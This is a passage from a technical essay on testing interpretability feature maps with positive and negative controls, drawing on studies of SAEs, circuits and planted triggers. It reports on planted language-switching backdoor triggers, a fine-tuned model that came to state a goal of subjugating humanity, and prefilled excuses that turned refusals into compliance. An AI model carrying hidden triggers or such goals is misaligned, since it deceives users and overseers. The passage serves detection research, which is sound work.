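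Developers can tune a pipeline to reproduce known links without meaning to. A developer who knows that chat models refuse unsafe requests would probably treat a pipeline that failed to show this as broken, and keep adjusting it. Famous links may therefore be weaker controls than they appear. The remedy is to set some known links aside until the method is final. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which studies how automated systems decide which discoveries to accept, takes a similar precaution by using separate texts to train its SAEs, to assign a concept to each feature and to test the assignment.

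### Rare, weak and abstract links

Bhalla and colleagues taught a model to bring up goblins. Among other changes to the training data, they wrote new preference pairs for 5% of Dolci's prompts, in which the chosen response brought up goblins and the rejected one did not. They were testing ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait, not testing their maps. But suppose someone used the goblin pairs as a positive control.

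If goblin pairs make up 5% of a dataset of 260,000 pairs, there are 13,000 of them. The prompt clusters that Bhalla and colleagues identify often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Suppose the chosen responses in each group shift by 0.2 standard deviations relative to the rest of the data. The $z$ statistic would be about 22 for the goblin pairs and 3.2 for the smaller group. In a map with 416,768 possible links, normally distributed noise would produce more than 500 scores at least as far from zero as 3.2. The method could therefore find the goblin link easily but fail to distinguish the rarer link from chance results.

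The goblin pairs might also be the wrong kind of control. If the 5% of prompts were chosen at random, no kind of prompt would predict goblins, and an accurate map from prompts to responses would show no link. A usable control would have to put goblins in responses to one kind of prompt, such as requests for recipes.

Biologists also worry about controls that are too easy. In a Western blot, they use an antibody to detect a particular protein in a sample. Pillai-Kastoori, Heaton and colleagues (2019), in *Antibody validation for Western blot*, accept samples that overproduce the protein as positive controls for routine blots, but advise against using them to check whether the antibody can pick out its target among other proteins. *RIPOSTE*, a framework for designing laboratory research, notes that researchers typically run quantitative controls at two or more concentrations. The equivalent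 for a feature map would be to plant the same link in 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the pairs and see at which percentage the map stops detecting it.

A convincing positive control needs more than a match in the link's rarity and strength. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to show undesired or unnatural behaviours. They found that how easily interpretability methods detected a behaviour depended strongly on the behaviour itself, how it was trained in, and the model's architecture. Large differences remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to detect.

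Some links are harder to find than others, probably in part because they are more abstract. A model with a habit of mentioning goblins uses the word "goblin", whereas a flattering reply might praise the user's insight, call an equation elegant or fail to mention an obvious error. A map could recover many links like the goblin one and still be poor at finding flattery.

### The whole pipeline, including the labels

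*Multicenter Clinical Validation of the Molecular BD Max Enteric Viral Panel* evaluates a test for viruses that infect the gut. The test's sample processing control goes through every step from breaking open the sample to copying the genetic material. A control added just before the last step could pass even if the earlier steps had failed.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an experiment on simplifying 24 simulated physical systems whose correct simplifications the researchers knew. All 24 passed the acceptance tests when the researchers supplied the correct answers, but only 17 passed when the software had to estimate the answers itself.

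Small errors can compound across the steps of a proposed explanation, so testing each step separately isn't enough. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks each step both on its own and in sequence with the steps before it. If a map had four stages that each handled 95% of links correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 81% of links would be handled correctly at all four stages.

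Labels are the last stage, and researchers can easily skip them in a control. Suppose a map contains a strong link between a cluster for unsafe requests and a cluster for refusals, but their labels are "questions about chemistry" and "formal tone". A researcher who finds the clusters by looking up known refusal features will count the link as recovered, even though someone who reads the map without knowing those features will miss it.

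Readers have no known features to look up for an unexpected link, so they depend on the labels. A control should therefore use labels made the same way as those for unexpected links. Bhalla and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the clusters from random examples, then browsed the examples as a check. If researchers correct labels by hand only for the known links, the control will overstate how well the labels work elsewhere.

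### A pass mark fixed beforehand

Suppose researchers look for the refusal link in a map with hundreds of clusters on each side. Twenty prompt clusters could plausibly represent unsafe requests and 15 response clusters could plausibly represent refusals, giving 300 pairs. The researchers count the link as recovered if any pair has a $z$ above 2. If the scores were independent noise, about seven pairs would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would exceed 99%.

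A better procedure would have someone who can't see the link scores choose one pair of clusters from the labels alone. The researchers would then check only that pair, whose score would pass the threshold by chance about 2% of the time. This also tests the labels, because misleading labels would probably lead to the wrong pair.

Researchers can fix a pass mark in advance and still choose it badly. Reblitz-Richardson divided a model's refusal signal into contributions from its parts, which should add up to the whole. The original rule required a total of at least 90%. The contributions added up to 305%, which satisfied the rule even though the calculation was wrong by a factor of three. The new rule required a total between 90% and 110%, and a corrected calculation gave 99.99%. Reblitz-Richardson published changes like this as dated amendments to the original plan, so readers could see what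 had changed and why.

For the refusal link, a pass mark based only on unsafe requests has a similar gap, because a map that linked refusals to every sensitive subject could pass. The researchers could also require a stronger link for unsafe requests than for harmless requests on the same subjects, such as questions about the history of explosives.

### A simpler method alongside

Suppose researchers plant the goblin habit in responses to requests for recipes, and the map recovers the link. A short program that compared how often each word appears in the chosen and rejected responses would also rank "goblin" near the top, even if nobody had specified the word in advance. Sorting the pairs by the words in their prompts would then link the habit to recipes. The map would have passed a real positive control, but this would not be evidence that its features reveal anything that word counts miss.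 Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to measure bold type, emojis and other formatting in a model's replies because it was objective.

A simpler method can also expose a link that the map recovered for the wrong reason. Suppose a chosen response reads "I can't help you build a bomb", while the rejected one gives instructions without repeating the word. A response cluster that tracks the word "bomb" will be more active in the chosen response. If its label is "refusals about weapons", the map will seem to have recovered the link between weapons requests and refusals, when the cluster only tracks a subject that the prompt and response share. Pillai-Kastoori and colleagues describe a similar problem in Western blots, where a single clear band of the expected size may come from a different protein.

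The researchers could score each link by how many of the prompt's words appear in the chosen response but not in the rejected one. If this score ranks the refusal link as highly as the map does, recovering the link is weak evidence that the map can detect refusal. They could also test the cluster on refusals that don't name the weapon and on helpful answers that do.

The most informative known links are the ones that simpler methods miss. If a map recovers 10 of 10 links and word counting recovers 9, only one link is evidence that the map is better. Reading a random sample can also miss rare links, since someone who read 1,000 pairs would see only about one from a cluster that makes up 0.1% of the data. The best controls are links that are both rare and hard to express as a list of words, because those are the links for which a map is most likely to be worth the effort.

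### What a count of successes supports

Suppose a map recovers 10 of 10 known links. A method that would miss some links in the long run could still get this result by luck. If it recovers each link with probability $p$, independently of the others, it will recover all 10 with probability $p^{10}$. A method with a recovery rate of 90% would do so 35% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

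$$p^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74$$

Ten successes out of ten are therefore good evidence against recovery rates below 74%, but they are compatible with a rate of 80%. The 74% bound comes from the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson method, which Palumbo and colleagues use to put intervals around the error rates in their tests. The two-sided 95% interval starts slightly lower, at 69%.

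| Known links recovered | One-sided 95% lower bound on the recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A single recovered link, however striking, rules out very little. The lower bound on the recovery rate also shows how much running the whole pipeline matters. In the experiment with simulated physical systems, the bound is 88% for 24 recoveries out of 24 and 52% for 17 out of 24.

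The calculation assumes that the successes are independent. Ten links to refusals, from requests about bombs, drugs, fraud and so on, might all depend on the same refusal cluster. The map would then recover either all of them or none, so ten successes would be little more evidence than one.

The bound also applies only to links like those tested. Suppose half the links that a user cares about are common and tied to particular words, and the map recovers 95% of them. The other half are rare and abstract, and the map recovers 20% of them, so it recovers 57.5% overall. If researchers drew ten controls from the common half, there is about a 60% chance that all ten would succeed, and the researchers would then report a lower bound of 74%. That bound would be correct for the common links but far too high for the whole set.

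Reblitz-Richardson had a similar problem with a count of zero. One experiment started a reasoning model's thoughts with an excuse for a harmful request, and none of seven refusals turned into compliance. The "rule of three", an approximation that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives an upper bound of 43% on the true rate (the exact figure is 35%). In a later test of excuses of increasing strength, the strongest turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance. The earlier bound applied only to excuses like those in the first experiment.

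### Assumptions that a control leaves untested

A control can meet all six conditions and still leave a causal claim in doubt. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers often present a successful check as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed for the evidence to single out one cause. In causal inference, this is the problem of identification. For instance, if steering with an SAE feature changes a model's behaviour, this shows that the feature is causally relevant, but not that the SAE has divided the model's activity into the units the model uses.

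Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which changing the expected direction inside a model produced the expected behaviour, but so did changing a direction at right angles to it. None of the ten papers they checked for statements of assumptions had a section on them, and five treated a check as causal support without distinguishing the two. In an audit of 30 papers, they counted 19 or 26 that did this, depending on how they resolved disagreements between two coders. The coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so the audit is weak evidence about what the full papers say.

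The objection applies to recovered links too. A map might recover the link between unsafe requests and refusals because the dataset's unsafe requests tend to be blunt and its chosen responses refuse blunt requests. Another SAE might recover the same link using different features. Lin and Liu point to a study in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

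*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests whether SAE features that are strongly associated with a particular next token also affect the model's prediction of that token. Ablation harmed predictions of the token more than the model's other predictions for 45% of the 405 features in the comparison, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The association was therefore informative, but the test gave no causal support for more than half of the features. Some of them may still have had a causal role, because an ablation test can miss real effects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly finds that claims in the field often go beyond the kind of evidence behind them.

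Checks that leave assumptions untested can still rule out broken methods. Lin and Liu describe the usual checks as necessary but not sufficient, and Palumbo and colleagues take the same view of their own tests, so a method that fails one can be rejected for the purpose at hand. Reblitz-Richardson's control showed that one measure was useless at that position for studying how refusal relates to morality, though it couldn't settle the relationship itself. The result required no theory of what causes refusals, but it did require the moral directions to be genuine.

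How much the objection matters depends on what people use the map to claim. Lin and Liu ask for identification assumptions only where a paper makes a causal claim. Someone using a map of Dolci's preferences makes such a claim only when they use it to predict what training will do to a model.

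## Where known links come from

A positive control that meets all six conditions needs a known link. Researchers can use a behaviour that others have already analysed in an ordinary model, build a model around a mechanism they choose, or train a link into a model and then look for it. Ordinary models are closest to real use, but nobody can be sure how they work inside. There is little doubt about a built model's mechanism, but the model is usually much smaller and simpler than the ones people want to understand. Training a link into a model is a compromise, because researchers know what they taught the model and the rest of it remains ordinary.

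### Behaviours that researchers have already analysed

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers call the task of predicting this word indirect object identification (IOI), and even small language models can do it well. The behavioural link is that when such a sentence repeats one of its two names, the model tends to continue with the other.

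In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation of how GPT-2 small does this with attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on the name and its position. This information keeps a later group, the name mover heads, from attending to "John", so they copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

If this is right, GPT-2 small represents three properties of the sentence: the subject's name, the indirect object's name and which of them comes first. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used these properties to test SAEs. For comparison, they built a supervised dictionary, whose features they constructed from the known properties. For each value of a property, they averaged the activations on all prompts with that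 value and subtracted the average over all prompts.

Suppose the average activation is (1, 1) over all prompts, (3, 1) when the indirect object is Mary and (1, 4) when it is Anna. The feature for Mary is then (2, 0) and the feature for Anna is (0, 3). To change Mary to Anna in the activation (3.2, 1.1), one subtracts the first feature and adds the second, which gives (1.2, 4.1).

Makelov and colleagues compared edits like this with a complete swap, which replaces the activation with one from a prompt that has the new value. Edits with the supervised dictionary led to the same next word as the complete swap more than 80% of the time, although each edit removed only one feature and added one.

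SAEs trained on IOI sentences did worse. Changing up to six of their features could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changed features to have a clear effect, and the edits often discarded nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained on IOI sentences but restricted to fixed random directions.

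That is a poor result for the kind of dictionary a feature map would normally use. However, Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, and both the SAEs and the model are old, so the result is only weak evidence about current dictionaries. The general SAEs did contain many features that matched recognisable properties, such as a particular name in a particular position, so a researcher who checked only for matching features would have counted the test as a success.

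The experiment also shows that an SAE can miss one property because of another in the same activations. At one name mover head, the activations contain both names, the subject and the indirect object, and ablating either changes the model's preference between them by about the same amount. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found features for many indirect objects but few subjects. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found features for more subjects. A map built on the original SAEs could therefore recover a link involving the indirect object but miss an equally important one involving the subject.

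### Comparing SAE features with neurons

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on larger models with *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models. In one part, researchers write down a simple algorithm that a model might be using, then test whether each method can find where the model represents the algorithm's variables.

To add 17 and 25, for example, the model might record that the last digits add up to more than 9, so it has to carry a one. To add 30 and 47, it carries nothing. Replacing the first sum's "carry" variable with the second's makes the algorithm return 32 instead of 42. Swapping only the features that represent the carry should therefore make the model write 32. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

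Mueller and colleagues tested SAE features and neurons, by which they mean the individual numbers in an activation. For both, they used the algorithm's answers to learn which features or neurons to swap, so the SAEs had more help than they would in a search for unexpected links. A supervised method, distributed alignment search, could also learn new directions from the answers. The simplest baseline swapped the whole activation. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B, averaged across layers:

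| Variable | Supervised directions | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a simple multiple-choice question | 95 | 89 | 76 | 62 |
| Position of that answer | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Answer to a school science question | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Position of that answer | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
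| Language of a city | 63 | 53 | 52 | 46 |
| Carrying a one | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

SAE features outscore neurons only on continents, by one point. The simple multiple-choice questions provided only about 100 examples, but the pattern is similar for the science questions, which come from a much larger dataset. These results suggest that a set of SAE features can match a variable without isolating it well enough for a clean swap. SAE features could still be useful for a map, because neurons are harder to label and the benchmark doesn't score labels.

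Every method scored about as well as chance on carrying. The methods may have failed to find the carrying variable, or Gemma may add numbers in some other way. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may contain no such variable. Nobody knows whether this link exists, so missing it can't be counted against a method.

The choice of tasks also matters, because developers have tuned many methods on IOI. Mueller and colleagues deliberately included both tasks that researchers had studied extensively (IOI and arithmetic) and tasks that researchers hadn't (the two multiple-choice tasks). They also keep a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

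### Why a published circuit is only a hypothesis

GPT-2 small completed 92% of Mueller and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) sentences correctly, so the behaviour is well established. Wang and colleagues' explanation of it is less certain. They inferred from interventions on the model's components that a small part of the model, called a circuit, produces the behaviour. If a new method finds a different circuit, either result could be wrong.

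Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), proposed three strict tests of whether a circuit really explains a behaviour:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone should perform as well as the full model, so each should do better than the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence:** once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
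- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers added at random.

Researchers applied the three tests to two circuits hard-coded into models and four discovered in trained models. The hard-coded circuits passed the tests. Two of the discovered circuits came from toy models. The one for continuing a repeated sequence passed independence and minimality, and the one for predicting variable names in Python documentation passed minimality. The other two came from GPT-2 small, one for indirect object identification (IOI) and one for predicting a year later than a given one, and neither passed any of the tests.

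Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about 50% of those in the year circuit with little effect. If the removed connections were superfluous, a perfect method would recover only about 80% of the published IOI circuit. It would score worse than a method that reproduced the original researchers' mistakes.

The published circuits are still far better than random circuits. Shi and colleagues compared each with 100 random circuits, and the two GPT-2 small circuits reproduced the full model's performance significantly better than random ones that contained 90% of the model. A failed equivalence or independence test is more informative than a passed one, because a circuit passes when the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss real problems.

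The results also depended on how the researchers removed components. When they replaced activations with ones from altered sentences, knocking out the whole model damaged IOI performance less than knocking out the circuit alone. This strange result disappeared when they used zeros instead.

The IOI behaviour can serve as a known link for testing a map from input properties to the model's output, whatever the mechanism. Testing a map of causes inside the model also requires knowing the mechanism, and the evidence for that is so far incomplete. In either case IOI is a narrow control, because the link depends on one sentence pattern and a repeated name.

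### Models built around a known mechanism

The two hard-coded circuits came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of input tokens that are the letter x. The program determines the model's mechanism, so researchers don't have to infer it from experiments.

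However, compiled models are a poor imitation of trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Researchers train SAEs to separate features they expect to be in superposition, so an SAE could pass a test on a compiled model without doing this.

Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to implement known programs. They first assigned each step of the program to a part of the model. During training, they repeatedly took the result of a step on one input and inserted it into a run on another input, in both the program and the model. They penalised the model when its output differed from the program's.

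This leaves a loophole. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 in one step, and the model adds the outputs of three parts to get its answer. The assigned part could compute 3x + 2 while the other two compute x and −x. The model always gives the right answer because the two extra parts cancel, and swapping the assigned part's output has the right effect. But when x is 1, replacing the output of the part that computes x with its value for x = 4 changes the result from 5 to 8. That part affects the answer even though it has no role in the program.

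To close the loophole, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the parts that had no assigned step and penalised any change in the answer. They trained their main models until every swap of either kind had the correct effect on held-out inputs. Of the 86 models in the collection, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their evaluation covers 16 of the program models and the IOI model.

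The new models' weights looked much more like those of ordinarily trained models. On 11 randomly selected tasks, their accuracy after ablations also correlated more strongly with ordinary models' accuracy than the compiled models' did. The known answers made it easier to compare methods. Of the five circuit-finding methods, ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison had been much less clear.

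Mueller and colleagues used a model of this kind to test how well methods identify the connections in the true IOI circuit, which they couldn't measure in natural models. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection from the circuit above one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. The best method scored 0.81. Activation patching on individual connections scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of their random baseline, although it had been the best method for finding circuits that reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI. They suggest that it may have scored poorly because it is slow to run and so was given fewer examples. Even so, a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour on a natural task may not be the one that the model uses.

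We can't learn much about feature dictionaries from these models, though. The IOI model in the collection has six layers and activations of only 64 numbers. Each model performs a single task, such as reversing a sequence, and Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their comparison because the models have too few features to show superposition. These models don't test whether a feature map can pick out a link from hundreds of thousands of candidates or whether its labels can describe messy text, and a map of a real chat model has to do both.

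### A planted switch of language

Researchers can keep the complexity of a real language model by planting a link in its training data. They know what they added, but they still have to check that the model learned it. For example, the developers of the Apertus models included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, in which a trigger leads to a reply in German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in early tests that the released models didn't respond to the trigger reliably, so a map that omitted this link would have been right.

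Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted two harmless triggers. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" it continues in German. The triggers succeed up to 99% of the time. The study can serve as a positive control because the input, the output and the link between them are all known, although Antoun and colleagues don't describe it as one.

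The study, published in September 2026, trained SAEs on the versions of Gaperon with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It tested features separately for two roles. A detector is active on triggered prompts and inactive elsewhere. A causal handle lets researchers stop or produce the switch.

To find detectors, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 samples of general training text. The translation requests were there to expose features that track French or German output, whatever caused it. They scored each feature by

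$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$, the precision, is the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts, and $R$, the recall, is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active. A perfect detector scores 1.

The search for causal handles used 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each. The model wrote up to 64 more tokens for each prompt, and a separate program identified the language. The ablation test added the trigger and removed up to ten of the features with the highest $F_1$. The steering test left out the trigger and added one feature's direction at four different strengths.

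An SAE's reconstruction can stop the model from switching language even when no feature is ablated. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted an ablation result only if the model still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts with the unablated reconstruction in place.

At two layers of each model, the study trained SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream. At the other layers, it used only the residual stream. The table gives the best results for JumpReLU SAEs, the study's main type, at layer 15 of the larger model, with training text that contained about 1% triggered examples.

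| Location of the features | Trigger | Best $F_1$ | Replies in the target language after steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP output | French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Attention output | German | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | German | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
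| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Every location had a feature that detected the trigger perfectly or nearly perfectly, but only the residual stream had features that were useful for changing the behaviour. A control that required only that the dictionary have a feature for the trigger would pass in all six rows, but it would fail in four if the feature also had to affect the behaviour.

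Each row reports the best of four SAEs, and the best scores in a row can come from different ones. For the French trigger in the residual stream, all four contained a detector with an $F_1$ of at least 0.998. Steering produced French in 89% of replies with one SAE, but in 4% or less with the others. The 95% interval for the 89% figure is 81% to 94%, which doesn't account for the researchers having picked the best result. In two of the four, the reconstruction alone eliminated the switch to French, so there was nothing left to ablate. Finding a detector was therefore reliable here, but finding a handle depended heavily on the SAE's settings.

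The near-perfect detector scores are also ambiguous, because the comparison for each language used translations and ordinary text but not the other trigger. A feature that responded to both the French and the German trigger could still score almost 1. In the SAE with the best French results, the same feature is the best detector of both triggers, so a map could wrongly label it "French trigger". In the larger model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had at least one feature that detected both triggers with an $F_1$ of 0.8 or more. The smaller model had no such feature in its 10 eligible layers.

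### What changes from layer to layer

Earlier studies traced the French trigger through the larger model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens at its last position, the middle layers carry the signal forward, and the MLP in the final layer converts it into French words. The SAE results broadly fit this account.

At layer 26, with the same enriched training text, the best French detector in a JumpReLU SAE scored 0.87. Steering produced French in up to 28% of replies, but ablation reduced French by only 6 points. Ablation still reduced German by 73 points, so the two triggers behave differently at this depth. A second type of SAE, Matryoshka, had a better French detector, scoring 0.96, but steering with its features produced French in at most 2% of replies, and ablation reduced French by only 2 points.

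At layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, so its $F_1$ was 0.32. Its direction mostly raised the probability of common French words. Steering with it or with the two other candidate features never produced French in more than 3% of replies. When Antoun and colleagues ablated all three, the share of replies in French rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. They conclude that features this late reflect the choice of French after the model has made it. A map might still link such a feature strongly to French output, because the two occur together.

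Features that detect a property poorly can also have a strong effect on behaviour. At layer 12 of the smaller model, no feature detected the German trigger with an $F_1$ above 0.25, yet ablating the best-scoring features reduced German replies by 86 points. A map limited to features that track their property cleanly would leave out the ones that matter most here.

### When the SAE has never seen the trigger

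In a search for unexpected links, nobody knows which examples to add to the SAE's training text. Antoun and colleagues therefore varied how much triggered text their SAEs saw. These are the best results at layer 15 of the larger model, with JumpReLU SAEs in the first two rows:

| Triggered share of the SAE's training text | Best $F_1$ (French, German) | Steering (French, German) | Fall after ablation (French, German) |
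|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 1.00, 1.00 | 89%, 0% | 79, 92 points |
| About 0.02% | 0.95, 0.95 | 95%, 7% | 38, 2 points |
| None | 0.82, 0.91 | 91%, 93% | No valid result for the SAEs that steered best |

The middle row matches the model's own training data, in which the trigger was rare. The best detectors were almost as good as with the enriched text, but ablation had half the effect for French and almost none for German. Adding triggered examples to the SAE's training text therefore makes the control much easier to pass.

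Without any triggered examples, steering worked well in both languages, but the SAEs had lost most of the signal that connects the trigger to French or German. When Antoun and colleagues passed triggered prompts through the same SAEs, the reconstructions reduced French to 16% of replies and German to zero. The SAEs had still learned directions that make the model write French or German, so a researcher who relied on steering might wrongly think that they had recovered the planted link. At layer 26, some of the signal survived. Ablation reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%, although the best French detector scored only 0.17.

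Steering with a single feature from an SAE without triggered examples produced German in 93% of replies. This casts doubt on Antoun and colleagues' suggestion that German is hard to produce by steering because it makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data. The enriched SAEs may instead have lacked a suitable feature.

Even the last row makes the search look easier than it would be in practice. The SAEs were trained without the trigger, but the researchers knew it and chose which features to test by comparing triggered prompts with other text. Someone who didn't know the trigger could not calculate those $F_1$ scores. In a stricter test, people who don't know the trigger would receive the model and a large set of ordinary prompts, and would have to find the link from the map alone.

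The trigger is also a fixed phrase of three unusual words, and a program can recognise the result. Success in this case is therefore good evidence about rare, sharply defined links, but weaker evidence about abstract ones, such as the link between speculative physics and flattery.

### Planted links between behaviours

Some planted links are more abstract. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits through preference data. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) planted links between pairs of behaviours. They define a behavioural coupling as a relationship in which fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour also brings out another. It differs from a behavioural link in that further training, rather than a property of the prompt, triggers the second behaviour.

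For the October 2026 study, Hahm and colleagues created three fictitious characters, each with two behaviours. Acaciawl prefers owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, the researchers generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, and mixed them with the same number of words of ordinary web text. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on this mixture, then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first of the character's two behaviours.

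To test for the second behaviour, the researchers asked the model 10 questions 10 times each and used another language model to judge the 100 replies. The second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model trained on text about Quanquer and then trained to express an interest in quantum mechanics began to produce replies stating that its goal was to subjugate humanity. The second behaviour never appeared after only one of the two training stages.

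These comparisons make the couplings well suited to be known links, since the researchers have shown that they planted the couplings and that the models learned them. Hahm and colleagues also have evidence about which pairs should *not* show a link. When they fine-tuned the Qwen model on a similar but different behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the second behaviour in the pair appeared in at most 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% when they fine-tuned it on the first behaviour in the pair.

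This selectivity is less impressive than it looks for Acaciawl, because the instructions for generating its documents included the statement that anyone who doesn't prefer owls has no preference among trees. The documents may therefore have taught the model the exception as well as the rule. The instructions for Quanquer and Ducky contained no such statement. The 100 replies came from only 10 questions, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent replies.

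Hahm and colleagues studied the couplings through prompting, steering and further training, and left the underlying mechanism to future work. Their steering experiment suggests that the link exists inside the model before the second stage of training. When they steered the Qwen model towards the first behaviour, the second appeared in up to 60% of replies for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. After they removed any overlap between the two behaviours' directions, it still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% respectively. Their steering vectors came from comparing replies that show a behaviour with replies that don't, so the experiment doesn't test whether an SAE's features or a feature map would reveal the coupling.

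To use a coupling as a positive control, researchers could build a causal map of the model after it has read the documents but before they fine-tune it on either behaviour. They would then check whether a feature for preferring acacias activates when they amplify one for preferring owls, but not when they amplify one for preferring cats. Someone who hasn't seen the documents should choose the features from their labels.

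A link may hold in only one direction. Fine-tuning on the second behaviour brought out the first in 100% of replies for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. A map that only records which behaviours occur together would show the same link in both directions for Ducky. Hahm and colleagues suspect that the plain style of the training replies worked against the rubber-duck style, so the model may still have a link in that direction.

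The study's hardest control uses behaviours that never occur together in the documents. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents that paired Ducky's hostility to friendship with recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of replies. The figures were 71% for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl on the equivalent tests. A language model checked all 8,098 documents across the three characters and found none that described the first and third behaviours together.

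A map of which features occur in the same documents would show no direct link between rubber ducks and whisky. The map would describe the data correctly, but anyone who used it to predict the effects of fine-tuning would miss the connection to whisky. To find it, they would have to follow the chain through the shared behaviour or use a map of the model itself.

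## Negative controls: random models, random features and shuffled data

A method that linked every property to every other would recover all the known links and pass every positive control. Only negative controls would reveal the problem, because they measure the false positive rate, the share of links known to be absent that the method still reports.

Few methods are that indiscriminate, but lowering the threshold for reporting a link moves any method in that direction. Suppose that a real link has an expected $z$ of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 from sample to sample. The feature-conditioned map that Bhalla and colleagues built has 416,768 possible links. If almost all of them are absent and their scores are normally distributed noise, the choice of threshold has these effects:

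| Threshold for $z$, in either direction | Chance of reporting the real link | Absent links reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 4% | About 1 |
| 3 | 50% | About 1,100 |
| 2 | 84% | About 19,000 |
| 1 | 98% | About 132,000 |
| 0 | 100% | All of them |

Someone who looked only at recovered links would choose the lowest threshold.

A handful of hand-picked absent links is too few to measure the false positive rate precisely enough. If none of 10 absent links appear in a map, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Even a rate of 0.1% would add about 400 false links to a map of this size, and ruling that rate out would take about 3,000 absent links without a single false positive. That is too many to verify by hand, but researchers can generate them by running the method on a network or dataset after destroying the structure that the method is meant to detect.

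### The dead salmon

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations.

The analysis tested many small volumes, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests. If 50,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 0.1% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 416,768 possible links and an overall error rate of 5%, $z$ would have to reach about 5.3.

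*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers replaced its trained weights with random numbers and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for multiple tests would probably have removed these correlations, but the researchers deliberately did not do so.

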